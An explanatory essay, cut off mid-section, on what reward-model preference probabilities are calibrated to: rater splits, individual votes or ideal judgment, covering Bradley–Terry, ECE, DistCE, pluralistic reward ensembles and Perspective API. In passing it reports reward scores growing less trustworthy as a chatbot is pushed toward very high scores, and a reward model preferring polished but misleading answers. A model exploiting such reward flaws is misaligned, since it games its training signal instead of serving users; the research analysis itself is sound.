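# What calibration means when the target is a distribution of human judgments

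## Reward models, calibration, and three things a preference probability can be about

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores answers written by an AI system. To build one, developers have people read a prompt with two candidate answers and pick the one they prefer, then adjust the model until its scores reproduce those picks. The scores then stand in for human judgments in training and evaluation. In the training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a chatbot produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the chatbot more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. In evaluation, developers use the scores to rank far more outputs than anyone could read.

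Some tasks no longer need a reward model, because a program can check a mathematical result or run a piece of code. Most open-ended requests, such as those for advice or explanation, have no such check, so reward models still score the responses. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the last stage of training for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, combines automatic checks with reward models trained on preferences.

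A standard formula turns a reward model's scores for two answers into a probability, say 0.70 that people prefer answer A to answer B. The usual test of this probability is calibration: among all the cases where the model outputs 0.70, the predicted event should happen 70% of the time. But the 0.70 could refer to three different things. It could be the share of a population of raters (the people who compare answers) who would choose A, or the probability that one particular person would choose A. A developer might also read it as the probability that A is actually the better answer, which a majority of raters can get wrong. The same 0.70 can be accurate for one of these and badly wrong for another.

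### From votes to scores

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a typical way of collecting votes. Paid crowdworkers chatted with a language model, saw two replies at each turn, and chose the more helpful and honest one. For a separate dataset, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. The researchers left the meaning of "helpful" and "harmful" largely to the workers' intuition. The interface also recorded how strong each preference was. Before training, the researchers discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences, which removed some of the close calls, and counted every other comparison as a plain win or loss.

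The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer. Where the original predicts the next word, the altered version outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer together. Call the numbers for the two answers r_A and r_B. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, converts them into a predicted preference probability:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

In its older form, each competitor has a positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as exp(r) gives the formula above. Equal scores give a probability of 0.50, a lead of 0.85 gives 0.70, a lead of 2.2 gives 0.90, and a deficit of 1.73 gives 0.15. Adding five points to every score changes none of these probabilities, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading a raw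 score as an absolute amount of value.

Training needs a penalty for bad predictions. The standard one is the log loss, which for each vote equals

−log P(the answer the rater chose)

Suppose that 70 of 100 raters prefer A on one item, meaning one prompt with its two answers. If the model's output is 0.70, the loss is 0.357 for each A vote and 1.204 for each B vote, for an average of 0.611. Raising the output to 0.90 lowers the loss for each A vote to 0.105 but raises it for each B vote to 2.303, and the average rises to 0.765. The average is lowest at exactly 0.70 because the votes' effects on the scores cancel there. If q is the current probability, each A vote pushes the score gap up in proportion to 1 − q, and each B vote pushes it down in proportion to q. These pushes cancel when 70(1 − q) = 30q, which gives q = 0.70. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a monograph that covers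 the same loss, describes training as continuing until the win probabilities "align with the empirical human win rates".

So the ordinary recipe already pulls a reward model towards the split, the share of raters who would choose each answer. The model may not match it exactly, because the Bradley–Terry formula assumes that one scale of quality lies behind every comparison. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of these methods by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), lists cyclic preferences and differences between raters among the ways real data break that assumption. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, yet two thirds of them prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of three scores can reproduce those splits. With equal numbers of votes on each pair,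 the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 0.50 for every pair, missing each split by about 17 percentage points.

The votes, too, reflect a mixture of influences, which the log loss does not distinguish. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists ambiguity, fatigue, task instructions, expertise and disagreement about values among them.

### Measuring calibration

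Let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, and let q be the model's probability for the event. The model is calibrated if the average of Y among cases with the same q equals q. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) specifies that calibration is relative to a particular human population and a particular distribution of items, which casual definitions omit. A model can be calibrated on the prompts in its test set but not on a different selection of prompts, even if the same people vote.

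The simplest check is a reliability diagram, which groups predictions by their probability and plots how often the event occurred in each group. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Anthropic's researchers drew a version for their reward models, plotting how often the higher-scoring of two replies had won the vote against the gap between their scores. Models built only on helpfulness data followed the Bradley–Terry curve very closely, and models built on the mixed data were slightly underconfident. Calibration mattered to the researchers because the scores would become the reward in training. They also found that the scores became less trustworthy as training pushed the chatbot towards very high ones, which is the change of distribution that *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* warns about.

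Expected calibration error, or ECE, boils the diagram down to one number. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, works through a toy case in which a classifier labels nine pictures as cat, dog or toad. Only the probability of the top label counts, and the event is that this label is correct. With bins 0.2 wide, the nine predictions fall into three of them:

| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
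|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.045 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 0.688 | 0.750 | 0.063 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 3 | 0.867 | 0.667 | 0.200 |

Weighting each gap by the number of predictions in its bin gives an ECE of 0.104. The figure is fragile. Bins half as wide raise it to about 0.18 on the same nine predictions, or to 0.24 if the one prediction at exactly 0.70 goes into the upper of its two possible bins. Nor does a low ECE make a model useful. Pavlovic's example is a classifier that answers "cat" with confidence 0.7 every time, on a dataset where 70% of the pictures are cats. Its ECE is zero and it cannot tell a cat from a toad. (ECE has a further problem when raters disagree about the right label, which matters a good deal for preferences.)

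When a model fails the test, a developer can adjust its outputs. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) did this because openly available reward models might be overconfident, using half of its data to replace each predicted probability with the frequency observed in its bin. This moves the probabilities towards whatever the labels record, so if the labels are votes, the adjusted probabilities are about votes.

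### Scores that reward the true probability

Because a useless forecaster can have a perfect ECE, statisticians prefer to grade probabilities with a proper scoring rule. Suppose an event has true probability p and a forecaster states x. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) calls a penalty proper if stating x = p gives the lowest expected penalty, and strictly proper if every other x does worse. The log loss is strictly proper, and so is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between x and the outcome (1 or 0). Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper. On the item where 70 of 100 raters chose A, forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 both predict A, so each gets 30 votes wrong.

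For a yes-or-no event the expected Brier score splits neatly into two parts:

p(1 − p) + (x − p)²

The first part is the spread of the outcomes themselves, which no forecast of that event can reduce. The second part is the forecaster's error, and a perfect forecast removes it.

Developers can also keep the spread of votes in the training data. A hard label records only the winner, "A" in this case, while a soft label records the shares, 0.70 and 0.30. Fitting to the hard label pushes the model towards certainty that A wins, because the label omits the 30 dissenting votes. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates the split by averaging several votes per item. This average is unbiased, and its variance is inversely proportional to the number of votes. The paper also shows that wherever raters disagree, a judge that can only output 0 or 1 does strictly worse under a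 strictly proper scoring rule than one that outputs the true share. Such a rule still has its optimum at the true split when each item has only one vote, though single votes can show less in practice.

### One item, three correct numbers

The item's prompt might ask about a tax rule, with a long, polished answer A and a short, plain answer B. Of 100 raters, 70 prefer A. The developer knows from one rater's record that he or she picks the long, polished answer on 90% of such items. A tax specialist checks both answers against the law, finds what looks like a mistake in A, and concludes that there is a 15% chance that A is the better answer.

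There are now three probabilities for the same pair of answers:

- 0.70 is the chance that a rater drawn at random from the pool votes for A. It equals the split.
- 0.90 is the chance that this known rater votes for A.
- 0.15 is the chance that A would win under ideal judgment, with full information, enough time and no mistakes.

The three forecasts do not conflict, because each is about a different event and would be tested by a different tally. Suppose 1,000 items have the same features. If each item went to one randomly chosen rater, about 700 votes would go to A. If the known rater judged all of them, about 900 would. If the merits of every pair were settled beyond doubt, A would be better in about 150. These counts would match all three forecasts. But if the known rater picks A 900 times and A is better only 150 times, at least 750 of those votes went to the worse answer. For random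 raters, the minimum is 550.

What cannot work is swapping the numbers around. The expected Brier scores, where lower is better, show what each forecast costs as a statement about each event:

| Forecast | A random rater picks A | The known rater picks A | A is the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | **0.21** | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| 0.90 | 0.25 | **0.09** | 0.69 |
| 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.65 | **0.13** |

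Each column is lowest at the forecast made for that event. For a reward model that outputs 0.70, that output is the best possible forecast about the pool. Read as confidence in A's quality, the same output is more than three times worse than the specialist's estimate. More training on the pool's votes would not help, since those votes already support 0.70.

Something similar happened to Anthropic's reward model, whose scores closely tracked its crowdworkers' votes. On a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, it scored 86% overall but was confidently wrong on three outliers. Each paired an honest admission of ignorance with a sophisticated-sounding but misleading reply. In the worst, the misleading reply gave 270 as the total number of US presidential electors, when 270 is the number a candidate needs to win. The researchers had told crowdworkers that lying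 isn't helpful but had not expected them to check facts, and the workers often preferred replies with dead web links. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. The three failures are weaker evidence than they look, because unfamiliar material may explain part of the error. Anthropic staff had written the worst of the misleading replies by hand, and the model had learned only from machine-written text. The dead links are harder to explain away, because the crowdworkers themselves voted for the worse answer.

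### Spread and ignorance

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variability in the outcome, and epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili might assign 50% to each answer in both cases, but a dictionary would resolve only the uncertainty about the word. In a weather example they borrow, a forecaster can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or can offer 20% as an uncertain best guess based on little data.

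On the tax item, the 70/30 spread of votes is aleatoric, because even someone who knew the pool perfectly would not know how the next random rater will vote. There can also be epistemic uncertainty about the split itself. If the 100 raters are a sample from a much larger pool, the true share could easily be five points higher or lower, and more votes would narrow that range. The specialist's 0.15 is epistemic if the question has a right answer. Either A is better or it isn't, so more checking should move the figure towards 0 or 1, though asking another thousand raters from the same pool would not.

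Knowing who is voting cuts the spread, p(1 − p), from 0.21 to 0.09, which complicates the definition of aleatoric uncertainty as the part that nothing can reduce. What counts as irreducible depends on what the forecaster is allowed to know. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with a picture of two overlapping classes that can be separated once the data include a second feature, and the rater's identity is such a feature. Knowing the rater doesn't always help, because a rater whose record on such items is an even 50% is harder to predict than the pool.

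Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) go further in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, arguing that "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are used for too many distinct quantities. They also point out that the data a model learns from and the thing it predicts may concern different events, as when someone estimates a coin's bias from a series of tosses. A developer who collects votes to learn which answer is better is in the same position, with the added difficulty that nobody has established how the votes depend on the answers' merits.

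### The missing event

The usual explanations of calibration obscure these distinctions. Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, collected several from research on language processing and found that each supports two readings. In a typical explanation, when a model assigns 70% to an event, "the event should occur 70% of the time". The event could be that the model's chosen label is correct, or that a human shown the same input picks that label.

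The two readings lead to different tests. Under the model-confidence reading, an evaluator pools predictions across many inputs and checks whether, for example, about 90 of every 100 predictions made at 0.9 are correct. Under the human-variation reading, the evaluator takes each input separately and compares each predicted probability with the share of people who would give that label to that input. The difference matters when a system spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers. The system may have correctly learned that people are evenly divided, or it may lack the information to favor any answer. The output is the same in both cases, but a user should respond to them differently.

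Baan and colleagues conclude that one distribution should not have to express both variation in the labels and doubt about the model. They argue that ordinary training finds a single best-fitting function from inputs to probabilities and does not represent doubt about whether that function is right. The probabilities therefore describe, at best, variation in the labels, and Baan and colleagues would keep them for that purpose. They would represent doubt about the model separately, for example with a module that predicts errors or a group of models whose disagreement indicates such doubt.

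This position paper reports no experiments, and it concedes a fair objection, that a test can be informative about a model that nobody designed to pass it. It also acknowledges weaknesses in the reading it favours: few datasets have enough labels per input, careless labelling is hard to tell apart from real disagreement, and one overall distribution can misrepresent the groups inside it. These points do not resolve the ambiguity in the definition, because even if one set of probabilities did well on both tests, an evaluator would still have to say which test a reported figure came from.

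Work on reward models also uses "calibrated" in different senses. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of reward models calibrated when the share of them that prefers an answer matches the share of raters who do. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) measures the calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2, a public test with four candidate answers per prompt, where the event being predicted is that the correct answer ranks first. They find that better-calibrated models also tend to be more accurate, though the match is imperfect. A good result in one paper's sense of calibration implies nothing about the other.

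Baan and colleagues' two readings leave the word "correct" ambiguous. In most datasets a prediction is correct when it matches the recorded label, which is often a majority vote. A is the correct answer on the tax item by that standard, but it is probably wrong by the specialist's. Separating model confidence from human variation does not distinguish these two senses of "correct", so the verdict of ideal judgment needs to be a target of its own.

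## The view that the target is the split among raters

For any item and any pool of raters, some definite share of the pool would choose A, so a developer predicting the split is predicting something that exists. That share may be unknown, but the developer can estimate it more accurately by asking more raters, and can measure how far off a prediction is. The verdict of ideal judgment is harder to determine, and on some items it may not exist.

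The split also contains more information than the majority label. From a 70/30 split between A and B, a developer can work out that the majority prefers A, that a random reader would prefer B with probability 0.30, and that most members of a random panel of three would choose A 78% of the time. The label "A" supports only the first conclusion, and is the same whether the split is 51/49 or 99/1. Suppose 70% of raters prefer a funny wedding toast and 30% prefer a sentimental one. There may be no further fact about which toast is better. A model that outputs 0.99 for the funny toast correctly identifies the majority preference but greatly overestimates the share of raters who hold it.

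### A perfect predictor with a bad score

*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) starts from the requirement that a classifier should count as perfectly calibrated if it outputs the exact distribution of human judgments for every item. This requirement is hard to reject, but expected calibration error (ECE) violates it whenever the recorded label is a majority vote and the raters disagree.

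On a set of items that all split 70/30 in favour of A, a perfect predictor of the split outputs 0.70 for A every time. Its top choice is always the majority label, so its accuracy is 100%, while its confidence is 70%. ECE is the gap between the two, 0.30. To bring it down to zero, the predictor would have to output 1.00 for A and so misstate what the raters think. The same arithmetic works for any mixture of items, because the perfect predictor's accuracy is 1 in every bin:

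ECE of the perfect predictor = 1 − average majority share

Baan and colleagues tested this on ChaosNLI, a dataset of 4,645 items with 100 votes each, from Nie, Zhou and Bansal's *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions* (2020). In its main task, natural language inference, a rater reads a context and a statement and decides whether the statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Two of the dataset's three parts come from older collections, SNLI (based on image captions) and MNLI (a wider range of text), and contain only items on which three of the five original raters chose the majority label. The third part is the whole development set of a related reasoning task. Researchers still use the dataset, for instance in *SHALA-LLM* (2026), a paper on training language models with ambiguous labels.

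The votes range from unanimity to a near three-way tie. All 100 raters accepted "There is a man running" after reading about a man running a marathon. After reading about an elderly woman crafting a design on a loom, 35 raters judged "The woman is sewing" correct, 34 judged it incorrect and 31 chose neither. The dataset's creators controlled quality strictly, so carelessness probably doesn't explain most of the disagreement. But they also warned raters that a detector would estimate their accuracy and that a low estimate might disqualify them, so some votes may be guesses about the expected answer.

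Baan and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on ordinary SNLI labels and tested it on the SNLI part of ChaosNLI. They compared it with a perfect predictor that outputs the recorded shares, and with a version of RoBERTa whose probabilities they had adjusted by a common method called temperature scaling.

| Measure | RoBERTa | RoBERTa after temperature scaling | Perfect predictor |
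|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority label | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Items with the options in the same order as the votes | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Average size of the entropy gap (lower is better) | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Average distance from the votes (lower is better) | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

The only predictor that gets every split right has the worst ECE. Its score of 0.25 also implies that the average majority on these items was 75%. The original selection favoured contested items, so the effect would be weaker on a dataset where, unlike in preference data, most answers are obvious. In the four preference datasets that Halpern and colleagues used in their work on sets of reward models, the average majority ranged from 63% to 84%, so a perfect predictor would have an ECE between 0.16 and 0.37.

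ECE computed against the majority label measures how closely a predictor's confidence matches the rate at which its top choice agrees with that label. On a 70/30 item, the perfect predictor's top choice is certain to agree, so 0.70 is a poor forecast of agreement. But the 0.70 is a forecast of how raters vote, and grading it as a forecast of the majority label is a mistake. A developer could keep ECE and replace the majority label with the vote of one random rater. The perfect predictor would then match the label on 70% of the 70/30 items, and its ECE would fall to zero apart from chance variation.

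That repair is incomplete because ECE pools items with similar predictions. Suppose raters split 90/10 on half the items and 50/50 on the other half. A model that outputs 0.70 for every item matches the votes on average, so its ECE is zero, but it misses the split on each item by 20 percentage points.

### Comparing predictions with votes item by item

Baan and colleagues therefore propose measures that compare the model's probabilities with the vote shares on each item separately. The strictest is the human distribution calibration error, or DistCE. If f is the model's probability for an option and h is the share of raters who chose it, then

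DistCE = ½ × the sum of |f − h| over all options

With two options, DistCE is the gap between the model's probability for an option and the share of raters who chose it. If the model gives 0.90 to an option that 70% of raters chose, the DistCE is 0.20.

The human entropy calibration error (EntCE) is the entropy of the model's output minus the entropy of the raters' votes. Entropy, −Σ p log p, is zero when all the probability is on one option and highest when all options are equally likely. A negative EntCE means that the model's probabilities are more concentrated than the raters' votes. EntCE doesn't measure whether the model favors the same option as the raters. If 70% of raters choose A and 30% choose B, a model that assigns 0.30 to A and 0.70 to B has an EntCE of zero, even though it reverses the split.

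The human ranking calibration score, RankCS, is the share of items on which the model ranks all the options in the same order as the votes. It ignores how far apart the options are, so when there are two answers, giving one of them a probability of 0.51 or 0.99 produces the same score. For such pairs, RankCS adds nothing to accuracy against the majority label.

Temperature scaling divides RoBERTa's raw scores by one number, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes every prediction less certain but keeps the options in the same order, so accuracy and RankCS did not change. Baan and colleagues chose the temperature, 2.0, on the test data itself to give the method its best chance. ECE fell by more than three quarters, but the average DistCE fell only from 0.26 to 0.22.

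An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the model gives three options probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, which a temperature of 2.0 changes to about 0.68, 0.19 and 0.12. If the votes split 70/28/2, DistCE improves from 0.21 to 0.10. If they split 95/4/1, it worsens from 0.05 to 0.27. Scaling applies the same correction to both items because a single temperature can't reflect which items are contested. Baan and colleagues saw this pattern in the real data, where scaling reduced both the number of very large errors and the number of predictions that matched the votes almost exactly. The average entropy error went from −0.26 to +0.12, so a model that had been too certain became too uncertain.

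To judge how bad these errors were, they built two stand-ins for a very good predictor. Each stand-in predicted the split on an item from 20 votes sampled from the item's 100. They compared how the errors were distributed across items, using a standard measure of divergence that is zero for identical distributions. The divergence between the two stand-ins was 0.004, while the divergence between RoBERTa and the first stand-in was 0.688, or 0.611 after scaling. The stand-ins had a small unfair advantage because their 20 votes were among the 100 used for grading, but that is unlikely to explain the gap. RoBERTa is an old model, so its scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the result still shows that a developer can nearly eliminate ECE while leaving most of the error in the splits.

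Baan and colleagues list among DistCE's advantages that it is a proper scoring rule, but this holds only when the evaluator knows the shares. With a single vote per item, the expected DistCE on a 70/30 item is 0.42 for an output of 0.70 and 0.30 for an output of 1.00. The overconfident output gets the lower, better score, even though the measure is meant to expose overconfidence. DistCE therefore needs items with many votes.

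### Why one reward model may not be enough

A reward model can predict every split correctly and still lead to a chatbot whose answers suit only the majority. If 70% of raters prefer answer A and 30% prefer B, the model scores A higher, and training the chatbot towards higher scores favours A for everyone. In a 2025 NeurIPS paper, Halpern and colleagues propose replacing the single reward model with an ensemble, a small weighted set of models that each rank answers differently. A developer could train a separate chatbot with each model, then show users several answers, let them pick a chatbot, or draw one at random according to the weights.

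The ensemble should reproduce the split on each item. Let p be the share of raters who prefer A, and let p̂ be the total weight of the members that score A higher. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if

average of (p̂ − p)² ≤ ε

where the average is over prompts and over pairs of answers generated by the original chatbot. An ε of 0.01 corresponds to a typical miss of ten percentage points. On the tax item, an ensemble of ten equally weighted members has no error if seven of them score A higher, and it makes no difference how much higher.

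Ensembles can also fit cyclic preferences, which a single Bradley–Terry model cannot. If three equal groups of raters have rankings that form a cycle, an ensemble with one equally weighted member per ranking reproduces every split exactly.

A perfectly calibrated ensemble always exists in principle, since a developer could include a separate reward function for each rater. But that would take as many functions as raters, and nobody observes a rater's complete preferences. Halpern and colleagues prove four results about improving on this approach.

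For a single prompt with m possible answers, a perfect ensemble never needs more than m(m − 1)/2 + 1 members, which is 46 for ten answers. But their first theorem shows that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can find such an ensemble in polynomial time, even when a developer knows every split exactly. An efficient algorithm would also reveal whether a given table of splits could come from any population of consistent raters. That would solve the known hard problem of arranging items in the order that contradicts the fewest of a given list of comparisons.

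By the second theorem, an ensemble whose size is proportional to 1/ε is enough for approximate calibration, however many raters there are. To see why, suppose k raters are drawn at random and their personal reward functions are given equal weight. On each item, p̂ is then the share of A votes in a random sample of k people, so its expected squared error is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). If random draws do this well on average, at least one draw must do at least this well. An ε of 0.01 therefore needs no more than 25 members. The proof shows that a good ensemble exists but not how to find it, because nobody can observe the raters' personal reward functions.

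The third theorem addresses the worry that matching a diverse population might require including a reward function that reflects extreme views. Halpern and colleagues score each function by how often it disagrees with a random rater on a random item. A function is an outlier if its score exceeds β times the lowest achievable score, plus (β + 1)√ε. For any β of at least 2, outliers make up at most 1/(β − 1) of the weight, and removing them leaves an ensemble whose error is at most (√ε + 1/(β − 1))². Suppose ε is 0.0001, β is 11, and the best function disagrees with raters 2% of the time. An outlier then disagrees more than 34% of the time, and removing the outliers raises the typical miss from one percentage point to at most eleven.

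The guarantee is much weaker where raters really disagree, which is where one would want it. On a dataset where an average of 63% of raters side with the majority, even the best function must disagree with a random rater at least 37% of the time. At a β of 3, an outlier would have to disagree more than 111% of the time, so no function can be one. Outliers are possible if β is low enough, but the theorem's limit on their weight is then more than half.

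The fourth theorem shows that an ensemble's measured error on a large enough sample of items reliably predicts its error on new ones, though larger ensembles need more data. Having only a few votes per item adds the same expected amount to every ensemble's error, so it does not change which one is best.

### What the ensembles achieved

Since an exact search is impractical, Halpern and colleagues build the ensemble one member at a time. The first member learns directly from the vote shares. Each later member learns to predict the difference between the vote shares and the current ensemble's output, and the researchers then recompute all the weights. They trained eight members per dataset, starting from Llama 3 8B, a small openly available language model.

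Three of the four datasets contain human judgments: MultiPref (9,413 pairs, 4 votes each, average majority 63%), HelpSteer2 (21,000 pairs, 3.5 votes, 74%) and a set of Reddit summaries (3,217 pairs, about 7.6 votes, 84%). The largest, PersonalLLM, has 263,256 pairs, but its ten "annotators" are scores from models, so it is a test of the method and not evidence about people.

On prompts held back from training, ensembles of two to four members had a lower error than any single deterministic reward function could achieve, and the gains levelled off at around six members. When the members ranked 100 answers to each of 50 prompts, their rankings diverged, though less for the Reddit summaries.

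The benchmark in this comparison is easy to beat. A deterministic function always picks a winner, which amounts to predicting 0 or 1, so its squared error on a 70/30 item is at least 0.09. An ordinary reward model read through the Bradley–Terry formula can output 0.70 and have no error. The experiment supports using several rankings instead of one when each ranking will be used to train a chatbot. It does not show whether an ensemble predicts splits better than one good probabilistic reward model.

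The ensemble's members also don't correspond to real groups of people. Suppose half of one population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, while in a second population all six possible orders are equally common. Both populations split 50/50 on every pair of answers. But B is nobody's first choice in the first population and is the first choice of a third of the second. An ensemble can therefore match every pairwise split and still be wrong about how many people like B best. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that only richer questions, such as asking raters to rank several answers, could settle this. They also doubt that a chatbot should mirror the population on highly contested issues, where a neutral answer or a refusal may be safer.

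### A public score for the share of readers

Perspective API, a free service for moderating online comments, offered the public a predicted split among raters. Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, launched it in 2017. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). It returns a toxicity score from 0 to 1, which researchers commonly took as the share of readers who would find a comment toxic. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025), for example, explains a score of 0.7 as meaning that 7 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic.

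The training data fit that reading. Between three and ten raters tagged each comment, and the label was the share who called it toxic, so a comment that six out of ten called toxic was labeled 0.6, according to a copy of Jigsaw's documentation in the user guide of ModsysML, a tool that connects to the service. However, the same documentation gives the score two meanings. It explains 0.9 as nine out of ten people finding a comment toxic, but describes scores between 0.3 and 0.7 as cases where "the model is uncertain". If the score is a share, 0.5 can be a confident prediction that readers are evenly divided.

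In practice, Perspective's scores did not match the share of people who found a comment toxic. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) collected five ratings for each of 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, using 17,280 raters in the United States. Only about half of the comments that Perspective scored at 0.9 or above had a median rating of "moderately toxic" or worse. If nine in ten people found each of these comments toxic, nearly all of them should have had a median that high. "Holy shit, you are perfect!" scored 0.83, though none of its five raters found it toxic at all.

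The test is somewhat harsh, because it counts "slightly toxic" as not toxic, and Kumar and colleagues' raters were not the ones Jigsaw had used. But Hartmann and colleagues also report that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half not, unlike any real stream of comments, and they conclude that the result does not correspond to agreement among raters. Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every change. When researchers rescored one widely used set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way.

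Perspective is still running as of early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December as its last day and offers no direct help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues complain that Perspective's score failed to show how raters split, and they still want any successor's score to reflect how much people agree rather than how confident the model is. Outsiders could check such a score only if they knew whose votes it predicts, and Jigsaw never documented who Perspective's raters were.

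### What a share leaves out

A split records how many people prefer A, not how much they care. Seventy raters might find A slightly better phrased while the other thirty find it degrading. The split would be the same if the seventy cared deeply and the thirty hardly at all. Kumar and colleagues' five-point scale shows how this information is lost. One comment in their data received two ratings of "very toxic", one of "moderately toxic", one of "slightly toxic" and one of "not at all toxic". Their cut-off counts "moderately toxic" and above as toxic, so 60% of raters called the comment toxic. Three ratings of "moderately toxic" and two of "slightly toxic" would also give 60%.

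This matters in training, where the score gap acts as an amount of reward. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 70/30 split corresponds to a gap of 0.85, however strongly the raters feel. If 99% of raters prefer the version of an answer without a typo, the gap is 4.6. A chatbot trained on these scores therefore gains over five times as much by fixing the typo as by satisfying the majority on the 70/30 question, which people may care about far more. Asking raters how strong their preferences are would help, though they may differ in what they mean by "much better" or "slightly better".

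Agreement among a large share of raters doesn't show that they are right, which is the main reason to prefer the verdict of ideal judgment as a target. Someone who wants to predict the split can reply that questions of taste have no right answer, but that reply doesn't help with the tax item.

### Whose votes count

The split on an item can depend on who rates it. Kumar and colleagues estimated how raters' traits changed the odds of calling a random comment toxic, holding other traits constant. The odds were 1.84 times as high for people who considered religion very important as for those who considered it unimportant. They were 1.64 times as high for people who identified as LGBTQ+, 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of toxic content, and 0.78 times as high for people who had only witnessed it.

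If half of the non-religious raters call a comment toxic, an odds ratio of 1.84 implies that about 65% of otherwise similar, very religious raters do. Each figure is correct for its own pool, so a model calibrated to one pool is miscalibrated for the other. Developers cannot settle which pool to use by collecting more data. They might choose the product's current users, the public of a country, or the people an answer is about, and each choice gives some people's judgments more weight than others'. The choice is usually made for convenience. Kumar and colleagues recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, where 40% of their participants were aged 25 to 34 and 3% were 65 or over.

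Even in a well-chosen pool, the overall split can hide how a small group judges a comment. Suppose a comment contains a coded insult that 90% of the targeted group and 10% of everyone else recognise. If the group makes up 5% of the pool, the overall share who find the comment toxic is 14%. A model that outputs 0.14 has a DistCE of zero, but a moderator who reviews only high-scoring comments won't see it. Pairwise calibration has the same weakness because its target is also the pooled share.

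Hartmann and colleagues propose reporting systematic disagreement by group instead of averaging it away. For the coded insult, that would reveal the problem at once. Halpern and colleagues are more sceptical of fixed groups. They argue that demographic traits explain only part of the variation, that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and that narrow groups leave too little data for training.

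Kumar and colleagues' data give the sceptics some support. The researchers looked for the Perspective score above which a comment should be hidden, first using one threshold for everybody, then one for each demographic group, and then one for each person. Group thresholds improved accuracy by at most 21%, and individual thresholds improved it by 86%, from 0.37 to 0.68. The second figure probably overstates the benefit of personalisation, because the shared threshold was a weak baseline, less accurate than a coin toss, and the researchers appear to have chosen and tested each person's threshold on the same 20 comments. Even so, the difference suggests that much of the disagreement hidden in a pooled split is between individuals, and that sorting raters by age, religion or politics would not reveal it.

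## The view that the target is one rater's vote

A developer can also use a reward model to forecast a single vote. The best forecast depends on whether the developer knows who is voting.

If the rater is chosen at random from the pool, the best forecast of their vote is the pool's split, as with the 0.70 on the tax item. The correct output is therefore the same as when the target is the split itself, but a developer can test it with only one vote per item. A model can pass that test overall and still miss the split on individual items.

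For a known rater, the forecast has to depend on who that person is, and it can be far from the pool's split. Suppose half the pool would always choose A on some item and the other half would always choose B. The right forecast for A is 0.50 if the rater is drawn at random, but 1 or 0 if the rater is known.

How much identity helps depends on how much raters differ. Let p_j be the probability that rater j chooses A, and let p be the average of p_j over the pool. Then

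p(1 − p) = average of p_j(1 − p_j) + variance of p_j

The left side is the best achievable Brier score for a forecaster who doesn't know who is voting. The average on the right is the best achievable score for one who does, so the variance is the gain from knowing. If half the raters choose A with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1, the equation is 0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16, and knowing who is voting removes almost two thirds of the penalty. If every rater chooses A with probability 0.5, knowing who is voting doesn't reduce the penalty.

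### The case for predicting individuals

A rater's vote can be observed. A developer who predicts that a particular user will prefer A can check the prediction the same day. Estimating how raters split takes many votes, and the verdict of ideal judgment may never be known.

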